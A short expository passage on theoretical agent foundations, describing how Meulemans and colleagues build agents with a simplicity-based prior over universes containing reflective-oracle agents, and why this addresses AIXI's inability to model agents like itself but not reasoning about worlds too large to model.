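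Meulemans and colleagues also construct agents for which the assumption holds. These agents start with a simplicity-based prior over a class that includes all computable universes and, through a reflective oracle, universes containing such agents. The prior gives more weight to universes with similar agents because they have shorter descriptions. Two unrelated agents that each take 1,000 bits to describe take about 2,000 bits together, whereas two copies of one such agent take little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior an agent's policy and its environment always have some mutual information, so each is evidence about the other.

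This answers the objection that an agent like AIXI cannot include agents of its own kind among its hypotheses. It doesn't give Emmy a way to reason about a world too large for her to model, because the universal version has unlimited computing power and an oracle that nobody can build.
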